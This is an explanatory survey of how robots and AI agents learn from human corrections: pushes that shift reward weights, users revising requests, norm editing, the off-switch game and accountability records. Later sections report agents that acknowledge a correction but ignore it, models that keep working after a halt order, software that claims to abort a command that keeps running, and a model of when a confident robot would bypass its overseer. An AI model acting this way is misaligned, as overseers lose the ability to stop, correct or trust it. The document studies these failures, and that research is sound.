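With more than one weight, it can. Suppose the coffee arm has two features, the negative of the path's length, so that shorter paths get higher values, and the path's distance from the laptop. The planned path has feature values (−1.0, 0.2). A push bends it into a path with values (−1.3, 0.6), which is 0.3 longer and 0.4 further from the laptop. The weights start at (1, 0) and the step size is 0.5.

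Each push therefore lowers the weight on length by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 and raises the weight on distance by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The table compares this robot with one that changes only the weight on distance. The lead is the reward of the corrected path minus the reward of the planned one, so the robot switches to the corrected path when the lead becomes positive.

| Identical pushes | Both weights change | Lead | Only distance changes | Lead |
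|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | −0.300 | (1.00, 0.00) | −0.30 |
| 1 | (0.85, 0.20) | −0.175 | (1.00, 0.20) | −0.22 |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.40) | −0.050 | (1.00, 0.40) | −0.14 |
| 3 | (0.55, 0.60) | +0.075 | (1.00, 0.60) | −0.06 |
| 4 | | | (1.00, 0.80) | +0.02 |

This assumes the arm can choose only between the two paths. A real planner can also choose any path in between, so the arm might start to edge away from the laptop after the first push.

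Changing both weights works one push sooner, but it cuts the weight on length to 0.55. The person wanted the cup away from the laptop. The way round happened to be longer, but they didn't mean that length matters less.

This does little harm when there are only two features, because the arm's choice depends on the ratio between the weights. Weights of (0.55, 0.60) lead to the same choices as (1, 1.09), so the arm just gives laptops somewhat more weight than it needed to. A third feature can cause a larger problem. Suppose the arm also has a weight of 0.5 on keeping the cup low, and the pushes don't affect the cup's height. Before the pushes, the arm would lengthen its path by up to 0.5 units to carry the cup one unit lower. Afterwards, it will lengthen its path by up to 0.91 units. The person has taught the arm to take roundabout low routes, even in rooms without a laptop.

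Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. In the example, it happens even though the person pushes perfectly. Real pushes add errors because it is hard to change only one aspect of a jointed arm's motion. Someone who presses the cup down towards the table may well tilt it too.

### One feature at a time

In 2018 the same researchers proposed that the robot should assume each push is about a single feature, according to the abstract in *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), a news item from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. The next push may be about a different feature. Ideally, the robot would calculate how changing each weight in turn would shift its best path, then pick the weight whose shift most resembles the push. This takes too long while the arm is moving, so the robot picks the feature that changed most. In the example that is distance, which changed by 0.4,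 while length changed by 0.3.

The shortcut depends on the units of measurement, so Losey and colleagues put all the features on a common scale. Even then, the shortcut can pick the wrong feature. If the person's push had made the path 0.5 longer instead of 0.3, the robot would have attributed the whole correction to path length. Each push would have cut the weight on path length by 0.25 and taught the robot nothing about the laptop. After the fifth push the weight would be −0.25, and the robot would take the corrected path because its objective now rewarded longer paths. Losey and colleagues' simulations can't produce this error because they hold the weight on path length fixed.

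In one of these simulations, a person wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to also pull it towards their own body. They had to intervene during 5.24 time steps on average when the robot changed every weight, and during 3.56 when it changed one at a time. When the simulated person pushed without error, the two methods did equally well.

Twelve people then tried both methods on a real arm. In one task the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both features needed correcting, the one-at-a-time method ended with significantly better weights. When only the height was wrong, that method was better at leaving the cup's angle alone but learned the height less accurately. This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the robot learned nothing about height from them.

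In both tasks, the one-at-a-time robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often, and people reported less need to undo earlier corrections. But they didn't use significantly less time or force to push the arm, and its actual paths were about equally good overall. The researchers had told participants which method the robot was using, which may have influenced their answers.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

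Both methods assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is correcting. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) points out that if the arm has no feature for its distance from objects, it will attribute a push away from the laptop to some other feature. Changing one weight at a time doesn't help, since the missing feature has no weight to change.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, proposed that the robot should learn less from pushes it can't explain. They developed the idea further in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). The robot looks at how the push changed the features it knows about, and calculates the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount. It then compares the two:

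confidence ∝ 1 / (force² of the actual push − force² of the gentlest push)

Suppose the arm's only feature is the cup's height. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes down with a force of 10, where 9 would have been enough, so the difference between the squared forces is 100 − 81 = 19. Someone else wants the cup upright and twists it with a force of 10. The twist also lowers the cup a little, which a downward push of 2 would have done, so the difference is 100 − 4 = 96. The robot's confidence that it understands the push is about five times as high in the first case.

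This confidence is the β of the noisy choice model, and the robot estimates it separately for each push. It then uses earlier recordings, in which the researchers knew what people were trying to correct, to turn the estimate into a probability that the feature explains the push. It multiplies the usual change in the weight by that probability. A change of 0.20 becomes 0.18 if the probability is 0.9, and 0.02 if it is 0.1.

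Bobu and colleagues recorded 12 people correcting the robot arm once each. Confidence in a push was significantly higher when a known feature could explain it. The other pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so an arm that trusted every push would have learned something false from them.

A further 12 people tried the method while the robot was learning. They corrected the cup's height or angle, and the robot had the relevant feature only some of the time. When the feature was missing, the cautious robot strayed significantly less from the behaviour the researchers wanted than a robot that treated every push as reliable. When the feature was present, the two robots did not differ significantly. People noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't think it understood them better or did the task better. Those ratings are fair, because the robot still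 had no way to represent what they wanted when the feature was missing. The method stops a push from wrongly changing other weights, but if the robot lacks the angle feature, the person has to keep holding the cup upright.

A low estimate could prompt the robot to ask for help. Merker and colleagues' robot arm asks for new demonstrations, but it can ask only about features it already has, so it would need some way to learn a new one.

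The method can also assign high confidence to a wrong objective. Bobu and colleagues tested a similar calculation on full demonstrations, in which people carried a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from people. Some of the paths also happened to stay well away from a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Adding features makes the right one less likely to be missing, but it also raises the chance that a wrong one will fit. Bobu and colleagues see no solution except more, and more varied, input.

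Low confidence is also ambiguous. It may mean that a feature is missing, or that the person doesn't push in the way the noisy choice model predicts. If someone's hands shake, a robot arm could wrongly attribute their corrections to a missing feature and learn too little from them.

### When people step in

These methods all learn from how people change the arm's path. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) also treats the moment people choose to intervene as evidence. Its data are 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects.

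Wang's method turns each correction into comparisons between pairs of moments. It assumes that the person preferred the corrected motion to what the robot would otherwise have done, and that the robot's motion was getting worse until the person intervened. Suppose the coffee arm is 60 centimetres from a laptop, then 40, then 20, and then someone pushes it away. The learner records that 60 was better than 40 and 40 better than 20, although nobody touched the arm during that time. An alternative version assumes that the motion improved up to some peak and then got worse, and the program has to estimate when the peak came.

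A small neural network learns from these pairs to assign a value to every moment. The true values are unknown, so Wang tested the learned values by using them to infer where the person wanted the object to go, on a grid with one-centimetre steps, and to forecast how many seconds remained before the person would intervene. The table gives the errors on both tasks from the runs that Wang used to choose among versions of the method.

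| What the comparisons assume | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in forecasting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path was better overall than the planned one | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| The corrected path was better at each of 30 points | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Things got steadily worse before the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Things got better and then worse before the intervention | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

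The way people corrected the robot best predicted their goal, and the lead-up to the correction best predicted when they would act. Wang combined the best version for each task by learning two separate values. In the final comparison, the combination did about as well on each task as the best single version, with no significant difference between them. It also worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not been trained on.

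The forecasts seem to depend on how the values change over time. When Wang shuffled the order of the values leading up to an intervention, forecasts got significantly worse for five of the six models, including the combined one.

These results do not yet show that a robot can learn in someone's kitchen. The network learned from examples labelled with the true goal, and the forecasts relied on the assumption that the robot already knew the goal. Every trial in the data ended in a correction, so the forecasts cover when a person will step in but not whether they will. No robot has yet used the learned values to choose its movements.

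The network is more accurate but also harder to read. When Wang replaced it with a weighted sum of the same features, the error in inferring the goal rose from 0.073 to 1.574 for the best version.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone drags a robot's arm away from a laptop, they also move it away from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. A few spoken words can clarify which of these changes they intended. In *QuickLAP*, Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues added language to physical corrections and reduced the error in the learned reward by over 70% in simulation. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposes having the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the objects around it until the motion is acceptable. The path's length and the arm's posture stay the same, so only the objects that moved can explain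 why the motion became acceptable.

The paper tests this with a cup next to a laptop, where the robot should avoid the laptop but not necessarily the cup. None of the models could infer which object mattered from corrections to the robot's path, and all of them learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been. When the corrections moved the laptop instead, a model that received hand-built descriptions of the gripper's spatial relation to each object learned something close to the right preference. Two models that had to learn such relations avoided too large an area.

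Those two models did better on a conditional preference, in which the robot should avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup but not a closed one. They learned it from examples with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" examples with a closed one. Their error with the closed cup was close to zero. The examples moved the robot but not the scene, but the results show that a correction can teach an exception as well as a preference if the robot records whether the cup has a lid.

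The researchers made all the corrections themselves, in a virtual scene where they could move objects freely, and they haven't yet tested how other people would use the method. It is also better suited to practice than to emergencies. Someone whose laptop is about to get wet can move it, but they can't make the arm repeat the same motion while they try the laptop in different places. If they move the laptop out of the way, a robot that learns only from pushes will learn nothing from that.

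### Signs that a correction has gone wrong

A person may have to push a robot repeatedly because of any of several faults. The step size may be too small, so the relevant weight rises only a little with each push. The robot may lack the feature the person cares about, and if it is a cautious robot, its weights will hardly change however hard the person pushes. The robot may also have missed a push. Bobu and colleagues' arm doesn't register another push until it has finished replanning, so two quick pushes can count as one. An engineer can tell these faults apart if the arm records each push and the weights before and after it.

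Unintended learning is harder to notice because it changes things the person wasn't attending to. An arm corrected to avoid a laptop might also take longer to cross an empty table, and its owner might not notice for a week. Losey and colleagues could count changes in the wrong direction because they had chosen the right weights. In a home nobody knows the right weights, but a weight that goes up after one push and down after the next suggests that the person is undoing an earlier change. The owner could also have the arm plan a few familiar trips before and after a correction, and check that only the trips past a laptop have changed.

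A robot can also keep a change after the reason for it is gone, for example when the laptop belonged to a visitor who has since left. A push doesn't show how long the person wants the change to last, and Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how and when a robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks.

A robot can learn little from a correction that comes late in its motion. Wang dropped corrections from the last tenth of the motion because too little path remained for a comparison. People may step in late because they trusted the robot or couldn't tell where it was going. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) questions the common assumptions that people correct a robot only when its objective differs significantly from theirs, and that they can accurately predict when a correction is necessary. In its study of 60 people, the robot's competence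 and how easily people could read its movements affected the corrections they gave. People were more sensitive to flaws in a highly competent robot. A robot that improves may therefore receive as many corrections as before, for smaller faults, and a designer who only counts corrections would conclude that it had stopped learning.

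## Correcting an agent in words, and when it should obey

A person correcting an agent in words can say how long the correction should last, what it applies to and why it matters. Pushing a robot's arm conveys none of this. Words can also correct an agent that has no arm to push, such as a program that books flights. The agent has to work out which of its earlier instructions the correction replaces, and its designers have to decide whether it may ever disregard a correction.

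### Changing the request halfway through

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested how agents that operate websites cope when a user changes a request partway through, in *When Users Change Their Mind*. They used 165 tasks on copies of sites such as a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A language model rewrote each task so that the user's first message was incomplete, mistaken or too restrictive, and a later message corrected it by adding, revising or retracting a requirement. The later message arrived once the agent had taken 60% as many steps as it took in a run with only the first message.

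The researchers tested six models from 2025. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed about 55% of the tasks within 30 further actions, and the weakest, Mistral Large 3, about 23%. Most of the successes came within the first ten actions. The table shows how Opus did with each kind of change. The right-hand column gives its results when it was not told about the change but was still marked against the final request.

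| Change | Success after hearing it | Success without hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

Every change was supposed to alter the correct answer. The 30% suggests that some of the retractions didn't, or that the marking was lenient.

In one task, the user asks how much longer it takes to walk to Carnegie Mellon University than to drive. After the agent fills in a starting point and requests a route, the user adds that they are starting from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the form and reports the times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the starting point and recalculates before answering. An agent can therefore understand a correction and still get the answer wrong because the web page reflects the old request.

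Opus did better when the change came late, succeeding 57% of the time at the 80% mark and 47% at the 20% mark. Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse with late changes, because more of their work is based on the old request. The evidence for this is shaky because somebody probably copied one set of figures by mistake. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are identical on every website at three of the four interruption points.

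They also didn't give the agents the complete request at the start, so it isn't clear how many of the failures came from the interruption and how many from the difficulty of the task. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared giving newer models the complete request at the start with giving them the requirements one by one, on 30 tasks. Giving the requirements one by one raised the score in 32% of cases, lowered it in 28% and made no difference in the rest. GPT-6.1 Sol tended to score higher this way and Claude Opus 5.5 tended to score lower.

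The full test has 181 tasks, with about seven requirements each. Some changes are conditional. For example, a user who wanted a daytime flight may accept an overnight one if flying by day costs over $150 more. The five models met every requirement in 28% to 43% of tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, but it also helped write the tasks and marked the answers.

With every model, the agent's next few actions suited the change it had just heard about in about two-thirds of cases. But these actions were a poor guide to whether it would eventually meet the new requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 met 68% of them when it had reacted well and 63% when it hadn't. One agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose the more expensive one. A person who sees an agent respond sensibly to a correction can't assume that it will still be following the correction when it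 finishes.

### Instructions that no longer apply

Some of these failures happen because old instructions keep influencing the agent. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations in which the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. They kept a withdrawn requirement in the test only if obeying it would spoil the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 fully solved 59% of the tasks when it got the final request in one message, and 18% after the conversations with the most changes. The other seven models showed similar drops.

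The length of the conversation explains little of this. In a control, the user stated the whole request at the start and then confirmed it for as many turns. The average score was 0.73, close to the 0.78 for a single message, while the matching conversations with changes scored 0.47. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) also found no meaningful improvement when GPT 5.1 reasoned before it answered. The paper cautiously suggests that training teaches models to use whatever is in their context, whereas a user who changes their mind needs them to discard some of it.

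One remedy is to keep a list of the requirements that still apply. In the tests of changing conversations, a second program that kept this list raised the average score from 0.37 to 0.47. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55, still far below the score for a single message. The model could still see the old conversation, which may be why the correct list wasn't enough.

The web-browsing tests support the same conclusion. Rewriting all the instructions so far as one up-to-date request raised DeepSeek's score from 0.65 to 0.72 and reduced the number of steps it took. Starting again with a fresh browser lowered the score to 0.59, because the agent lost work that was still useful. *Serving a Revisable World* (2026) applies the same idea to the servers that run coding agents. If a user tells an agent to leave a program's interface alone and change only its inner workings, the server should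 block further output from the abandoned plan but keep the processing the model has already done on the code, since the new plan needs it too.

### From one correction to a standing rule

A user who says "clean up the temporary files before you finish" probably means it for every task, while one who says "leave the files this time" means only the current task.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sorts such corrections without retraining the agent. The program works out whether the user meant a correction to last, where it applies and what exceptions it has, then compares the correction with the stored rules. If the meaning or scope stays unclear, the program doesn't make the correction an active rule. It deletes an existing requirement only when the user takes it back, and the user's latest instruction overrides any stored rule. Each rule has to be based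 on something the user said, unlike a preference that an agent guesses from someone's edits.

Where possible, the program also writes a check to run on the agent's later work. The researchers had found that remembering a correction wasn't enough. They collected real cases in which coding agents had ignored a correction, and tested six models on 19 new tasks with 29 such preferences.

| What the agent had to go on | Preferences followed |
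|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% |
| A memory system that looked up past corrections | 43% |
| The relevant rules in plain English | 54% |
| All the rules in plain English | 55% |
| The relevant rules, with explicit conditions and checks | 70% |

Agents often acknowledged a correction, or even repeated the rule in their plans, and then failed to follow it. Their written explanations are unreliable for the same reason, which is that what an agent writes may not match what it does.

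The full program did well in tests with simulated users, who gave corrections during a set of learning tasks and then stopped. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol violated the users' preferences 100% of the time with no memory, 82% with the best rival method and 39% with the new one. In a set of travel-planning tasks, the new method beat the same rival by only three percentage points. Users will still find it tiresome to repeat two corrections in five. The simulated users also had fixed preferences, which makes them easier to learn from than people.

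### "You must", "you may" and "suppose"

The simulated shopping robot that can afford only one of two items stores its norms as explicit rules, so a person can edit them directly. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) let the robot's owner edit the rules in English.

| What the owner says | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| "You must not leave the store" | Adds a rule against leaving |
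| "You may leave the store" | Deletes that rule |
| "Suppose you didn't have to leave the store while holding everything" | Works out what it would have done without that rule, but keeps the rule |
| "Make it so" | Puts into effect the change it was only supposing |

"Suppose" is the most useful of these, because the owner can find out what a change would do before making it. An owner who is tired of hearing about the missing watch might want to drop the rule about bringing everything home. If the owner asks what the robot would have done without that rule, it answers that it would have left the store without breaking any rules. It would have bought nothing, since no other rule gives it a reason to shop.

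After the owner adds the rule against leaving, the robot lists leaving the store among its rule violations, even though it left before the rule existed. Its answer is correct about what the new rule forbids, but anyone who hears it later could think the robot had disobeyed an order.

The system gives each new rule priority over all the earlier ones, which is risky. Suppose the robot starts with only the rule against stealing, and the owner then says that it must leave with everything. The new rule outranks the old one, so the robot pays for one item and steals the other. If the owner had given the same two rules in the opposite order, the robot would not have stolen anything. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that the robot could describe what it would do with the new rule at different priorities and ask which behavior the owner prefers.

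To delete a rule, the owner has to state it exactly. Saying "you may" removes the rule altogether, although in everyday speech the phrase often grants permission for one occasion. Anyone within earshot could delete the rule against stealing. The researchers propose that only trusted users should be able to remove rules, and that nobody should be able to remove certain moral ones. They demonstrated the system with sample conversations and didn't test whether people could use it safely.

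### Corrections that come with a reason

An order such as "you must not leave" gives an agent a rule but not its purpose. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) designed an agent that people correct by stating what it should have done and the fact that made this the right thing to do. They call whoever gives the correction a moral judge.

Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If someone is standing on the bridge, the robot can't cross without pushing them into the water. It has two rules:

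- If someone is on the bridge, wait.
- If someone is drowning, rescue them.

These are default rules, an idea the researchers take from the philosopher John Horty. A default rule holds unless a conflicting rule with higher priority also applies. Suppose the robot has learned both rules but not which has priority. One person is drowning, and another is on the bridge the robot must cross to reach the drowning person.

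1. The robot looks for a next move that fits both rules. The rescue has to begin with a step towards the bridge, which waiting forbids, so no move fits both.
2. It chooses one of the rules at random. Suppose it chooses to wait.
3. It removes every move that breaks the chosen rule from its options. It can still move along the shore or stand still.
4. The judge tells it that it should have rescued the person, because they were drowning.
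5. The robot checks whether it has a rule that links drowning to rescue. It does, so it gives that rule priority over the one it followed.

If the robot hadn't had a rule about drowning, it would have added one at the last step. So the same kind of correction can teach it a new duty or settle a conflict between two it already has.

The robot learns from the reason where else the correction applies. If the judge had only said "go", the robot might have concluded that it should hurry, or that it could ignore people on bridges. Because the judge mentioned drowning, the robot will also stop for someone in the water when the bridge is empty. It can later cite the drowning person as its reason, and that explanation will be faithful because the rule determined which moves the robot considered.

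Baum and colleagues distinguish between an action that the agent's own reasons support and one that the reasons in the world support. If a judge taught the robot to leave people in the water because the package was urgent, only the robot's own reasons would support its behaviour.

The robot may also learn more from the correction than the judge meant. It records that a person is on the bridge but not how many people are, so after one correction it would push five people into the river to reach one. A judge who objected would have to persuade the designers to make the robot record crowds as a separate fact. People could disagree even about the case with one person on the bridge. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a thesis that describes the first working version, Dargasz (2025) considers it arguably sound for the robot to push one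 person off the bridge to save another. Someone who disagrees at least knows which priority to dispute.

The working version treats the duty not to push people as a limit on the robot's moves, and the duty to rescue them as a task it has to learn by practice. In tests on simulated bridges, the robot learned its reasons from corrections and acted on them. The judge was a program with hand-written rules, so the tests don't show how well the robot would learn from a person.

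### When two judges disagree

People contradict each other and themselves, but the published procedure only adds priorities and never removes them. Suppose that after the first judge has put rescue above waiting, a second judge sees the robot push someone off the bridge and tells it that it should have waited, because a person was there. Each rule would now outrank the other. Under Horty's definitions, each would then defeat the other and neither would bind the robot, even though both judges thought it had a duty in this situation.

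Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work and plan to use an automated judge that is always consistent. This avoids contradictory feedback, but the people who write the judge's rules then have to settle any disagreement themselves. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes a later design for the same kind of agent, in which the judge can be a committee of experts. The committee can debate before sending the robot a single verdict, but it will be slower than a bystander who corrects the robot on the spot.

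Always following the newest correction would be simple, but the robot's priorities would then depend on who spoke last. The robot could instead ask about any correction that contradicts an earlier one. The second judge may have seen something the first didn't, such as a lifeguard already swimming towards the drowning person. In that case both judges were right, and the robot needs a third rule instead of a new priority.

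### The value of waiting for a person

A robot that infers what people want could treat an order as evidence to weigh against everything else it has seen. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when such a robot would let a person switch it off. In their model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. Its goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain what that is.

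Suppose the robot believes that its plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

If it waits, a person who never errs will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, they allow a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

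0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

This is above zero, and waiting is therefore the best choice, as long as the person errs less than about 43% of the time.

Now suppose the robot has watched the person for longer and puts the probability that the plan is good at 0.95. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5, and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so the robot will bypass anyone who errs more than about 9.5% of the time. If it becomes 99.9% sure that the plan is good, it will bypass anyone who errs more than 0.2% of the time.

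A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err less when more is at stake, and they get the same pattern. They prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the plan could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot useful information about the plan. If the person chose at random, the decision would carry no such information, and the robot would do better to decide for itself.

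Sometimes people would want an agent not to obey. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of available actions. They also point out that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their model. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide whether to go ahead.

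### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question from a single off switch to a long series of orders. In each round a person orders an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it thinks the person would prefer, judging from all their orders so far. The person usually orders the best action but sometimes makes a mistake.

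A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person. A robot that has a correct model and averages over everything the person might want does at least as well in every round, and does better overall unless the person is perfectly rational. In the long run it obeys exactly as often as the person is right, so if someone gives the best order 80% of the time, a robot that has fully learned their preferences will disobey the other 20%. People who make more mistakes have more to gain from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what they want.

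All this assumes that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. Suppose the coffee arm's model includes only the length of each route. Three routes have lengths of 1, 2 and 3, and the person orders the arm to take the second because only that one avoids the laptop. The arm would choose the first route if it preferred short routes and the third if it preferred long ones. No weight it could give to length would make the second route better than both of the others, so the arm treats the order as a mistake and doesn't follow it, however often the person repeats it.

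In simulations, robots that lacked some relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that obeyed every order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

They also found a way for the robot to detect that it is missing a feature. The robot estimates which weights best explain the orders. If it uses only one order, it should nearly always agree with that order, because some set of weights will usually make it the best choice. So the robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their test, and checks whether it can explain each order separately. If it often can't, it probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. The coffee arm would fail this check the first time someone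 sent it along the middle route. In simulations, robots that used the check did better when features were missing and no worse when they weren't.

The check can only detect orders that no weights would explain. If the person had ordered the longest route to avoid the laptop, the arm would have inferred that they liked long routes, and the order would have passed the check. The simulated people's mistakes also followed the robot's model of human error, and each order was independent of the last.

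### Making an order to stop binding

The off-switch calculation uses the robot's own probabilities, so the robot is most likely to override a person when it is confident, whether or not it is right. Suppose it thinks a plan is good with probability 0.95 and knows that the person errs 20% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 7.4, so it acts. If its confidence is justified, overriding the person gains 1.1. If the true probability is 0.6, acting is worth −2 and waiting 3.2, so overriding loses 5.2. A designer who thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that the true probability is 0.6 rather than 0.95 should make the robot wait.

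The robot can't make this calculation reliably, because a missing feature distorts its estimates of both the person and the plan. If the arm has no feature for laptops, the person's orders will look odd to it, and it will infer that the person is careless. A person will also most want to stop the robot in the situations it models least accurately.

This argument is stronger for making orders to stop binding than for making all orders binding. Stopping usually does little harm, whereas obeying an order to act can do serious harm. A robot should still refuse to fetch a colleague's backpack for someone who wants to get into the colleague's laptop. It also doesn't have to obey everyone who tells it to stop. The car could ignore the toddler and obey a parent on the phone. After stopping, the robot can still learn from the order by asking what was wrong and treating the order as evidence about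 what to do next time.

Agents don't reliably stop when told to. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, gave agents a routine check of a server and sent them an order to halt after the first or second command. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never stopped in 40 attempts. They didn't mention the order when it appeared in the output of their commands, and when it arrived as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time. These models are old, and newer ones may behave better, but an operator can't tell in advance whether a particular model will stop. A small program outside the model, which ended the run when it detected the order, worked in all 120 trials with six models.

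Even then, a stop has to end everything the agent has started. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a test of the software that connects a model to its tools. In all three trials, a user interrupted a 30-second command and the software immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to the end and made its changes. A proper stop also has to withdraw any open requests for approval and halt any helper agents, or the job may continue.

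A robot arm needs a more careful way to stop than a power cut. If someone shouts "stop" while it is tilting a cup over a keyboard, freezing would pour out the rest of the coffee. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halt orders lets an agent take the smallest step that leaves things safe, and forbids it to treat an unfinished task as a reason to continue. For the coffee arm, that step might be to turn the cup upright and hold still. Its designers should choose the step beforehand, because an arm left to judge safety for itself could choose to finish the delivery as the safest option.

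## Keeping a record by which others can judge

Stopping the coffee arm limits the damage, but people still have to decide who pays for a wet laptop and what should change before the arm carries another cup. To decide, they need someone who is accountable for the arm and a way to find out what it did and why. The arm's makers and owners have to arrange both in advance, because nobody can record what the arm saw afterwards.

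### From a question to a new norm

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes how accountability could work among robots, programs and people who depend on one another. It draws on research about governments, companies and hospitals, and starts from much the same relationship that Bovens defined, in which one party gives an account and answers questions, and another makes a judgement that can lead to remedies.

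In a fictional example, a human operator supervises robots and drones after an earthquake. One robot delivers supplies hours late, and injured people get worse while they wait. The operator asks why it didn't take the direct route, and the robot says a rescue robot was in the way. On its detour it met an obstacle that wasn't on its map, so the operator asks why it hadn't requested a new map. The robot has a norm against requesting one unless the old map is at least a day out of date, and its map was two hours old.

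The robot had followed its norm, so the operator changes the norm to allow robots, after an earthquake, to replace a map that is only an hour old. The operator also sends another drone with the supplies and postpones the mapping drones' maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator must also answer to a supervisor, who finds that the operator never asked a technician about the maintenance and makes that consultation a new norm.

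A judgement can lead to several remedies at once. Someone can fix the failure, compensate the people it harmed, punish whoever was at fault, or change a rule to prevent another failure. Some of these make sense even when nobody was at fault. But Cranefield and Oren warn that rules added after each failure can accumulate into bureaucracy, and that an inquiry has drawbacks too. If a taxi driver estimates that a trip will take 20 to 30 minutes and it takes 25, the passenger has no reason to demand an explanation, even though 20 was possible.

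### What the arm should write down

Cranefield and Oren call the record of a task its trace. The trace holds the relevant facts at each decision, the options the agent considered, its choice and justification, and the result. They treat the agent's general way of making decisions as separate information. For an agent that learns from people, that information changes with every lesson, so the record also needs a history of the learning.

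| Entry | Example from the coffee arm |
|---|---|
| Whose behaviour it learned from | Ten demonstrations by two of the maker's staff |
| Version of the reward or norms in force | Version 3: a penalty of 0.8 for passing the laptop |
| What it perceived | A full cup, and a laptop beside the short route |
| Alternatives it considered | Short route: −1.8; long route: −2 |
| Reason it gave at the time | "The short route is better, even counting the laptop" |
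| Each correction, with its time and author | Tuesday 14:05: Ben pushed the cup off the long route |
| Effect of the correction | The penalty fell from 1.3 to 0.8 |
| What it relearned | It now prefers the short route; no other weight changed |
| Result | Wednesday 10:30: coffee on the laptop |

The arm should store its reason before it moves, so that nobody can adjust the reason to fit the outcome. It should also keep the exact version of its reward, so an investigator can rerun the decision and check whether the stored reason produced it.

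Few people could read such a record in full. Lechterman (2021) mentions in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that when Reddit published code showing how its content moderation worked, prominent computer scientists couldn't agree on how to interpret it. Cranefield and Oren suggest that the agent could start with a summary and add detail as people ask for it. They want it to answer "what if" questions as well as "why" questions, since someone considering a new rule needs to know what it would have changed.

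### A spill after opposite corrections

Suppose Ana and Ben share an office and a coffee arm. The arm has the same two routes as before, a short one past Ana's laptop and a long one that avoids it. Each push changes w, the penalty for passing the laptop, by 0.5.

| When | What happened | w afterwards | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The arm arrives from the maker | 0.8 | −1.8 | −2 |
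| Monday 09:10 | Ana pushes the cup away from her laptop | 1.3 | −2.3 | −2 |
| Tuesday 14:05 | Ben pushes the cup off the long route | 0.8 | −1.8 | −2 |
| Wednesday 10:30 | The arm takes the short route and spills coffee on the laptop | 0.8 | −1.8 | −2 |

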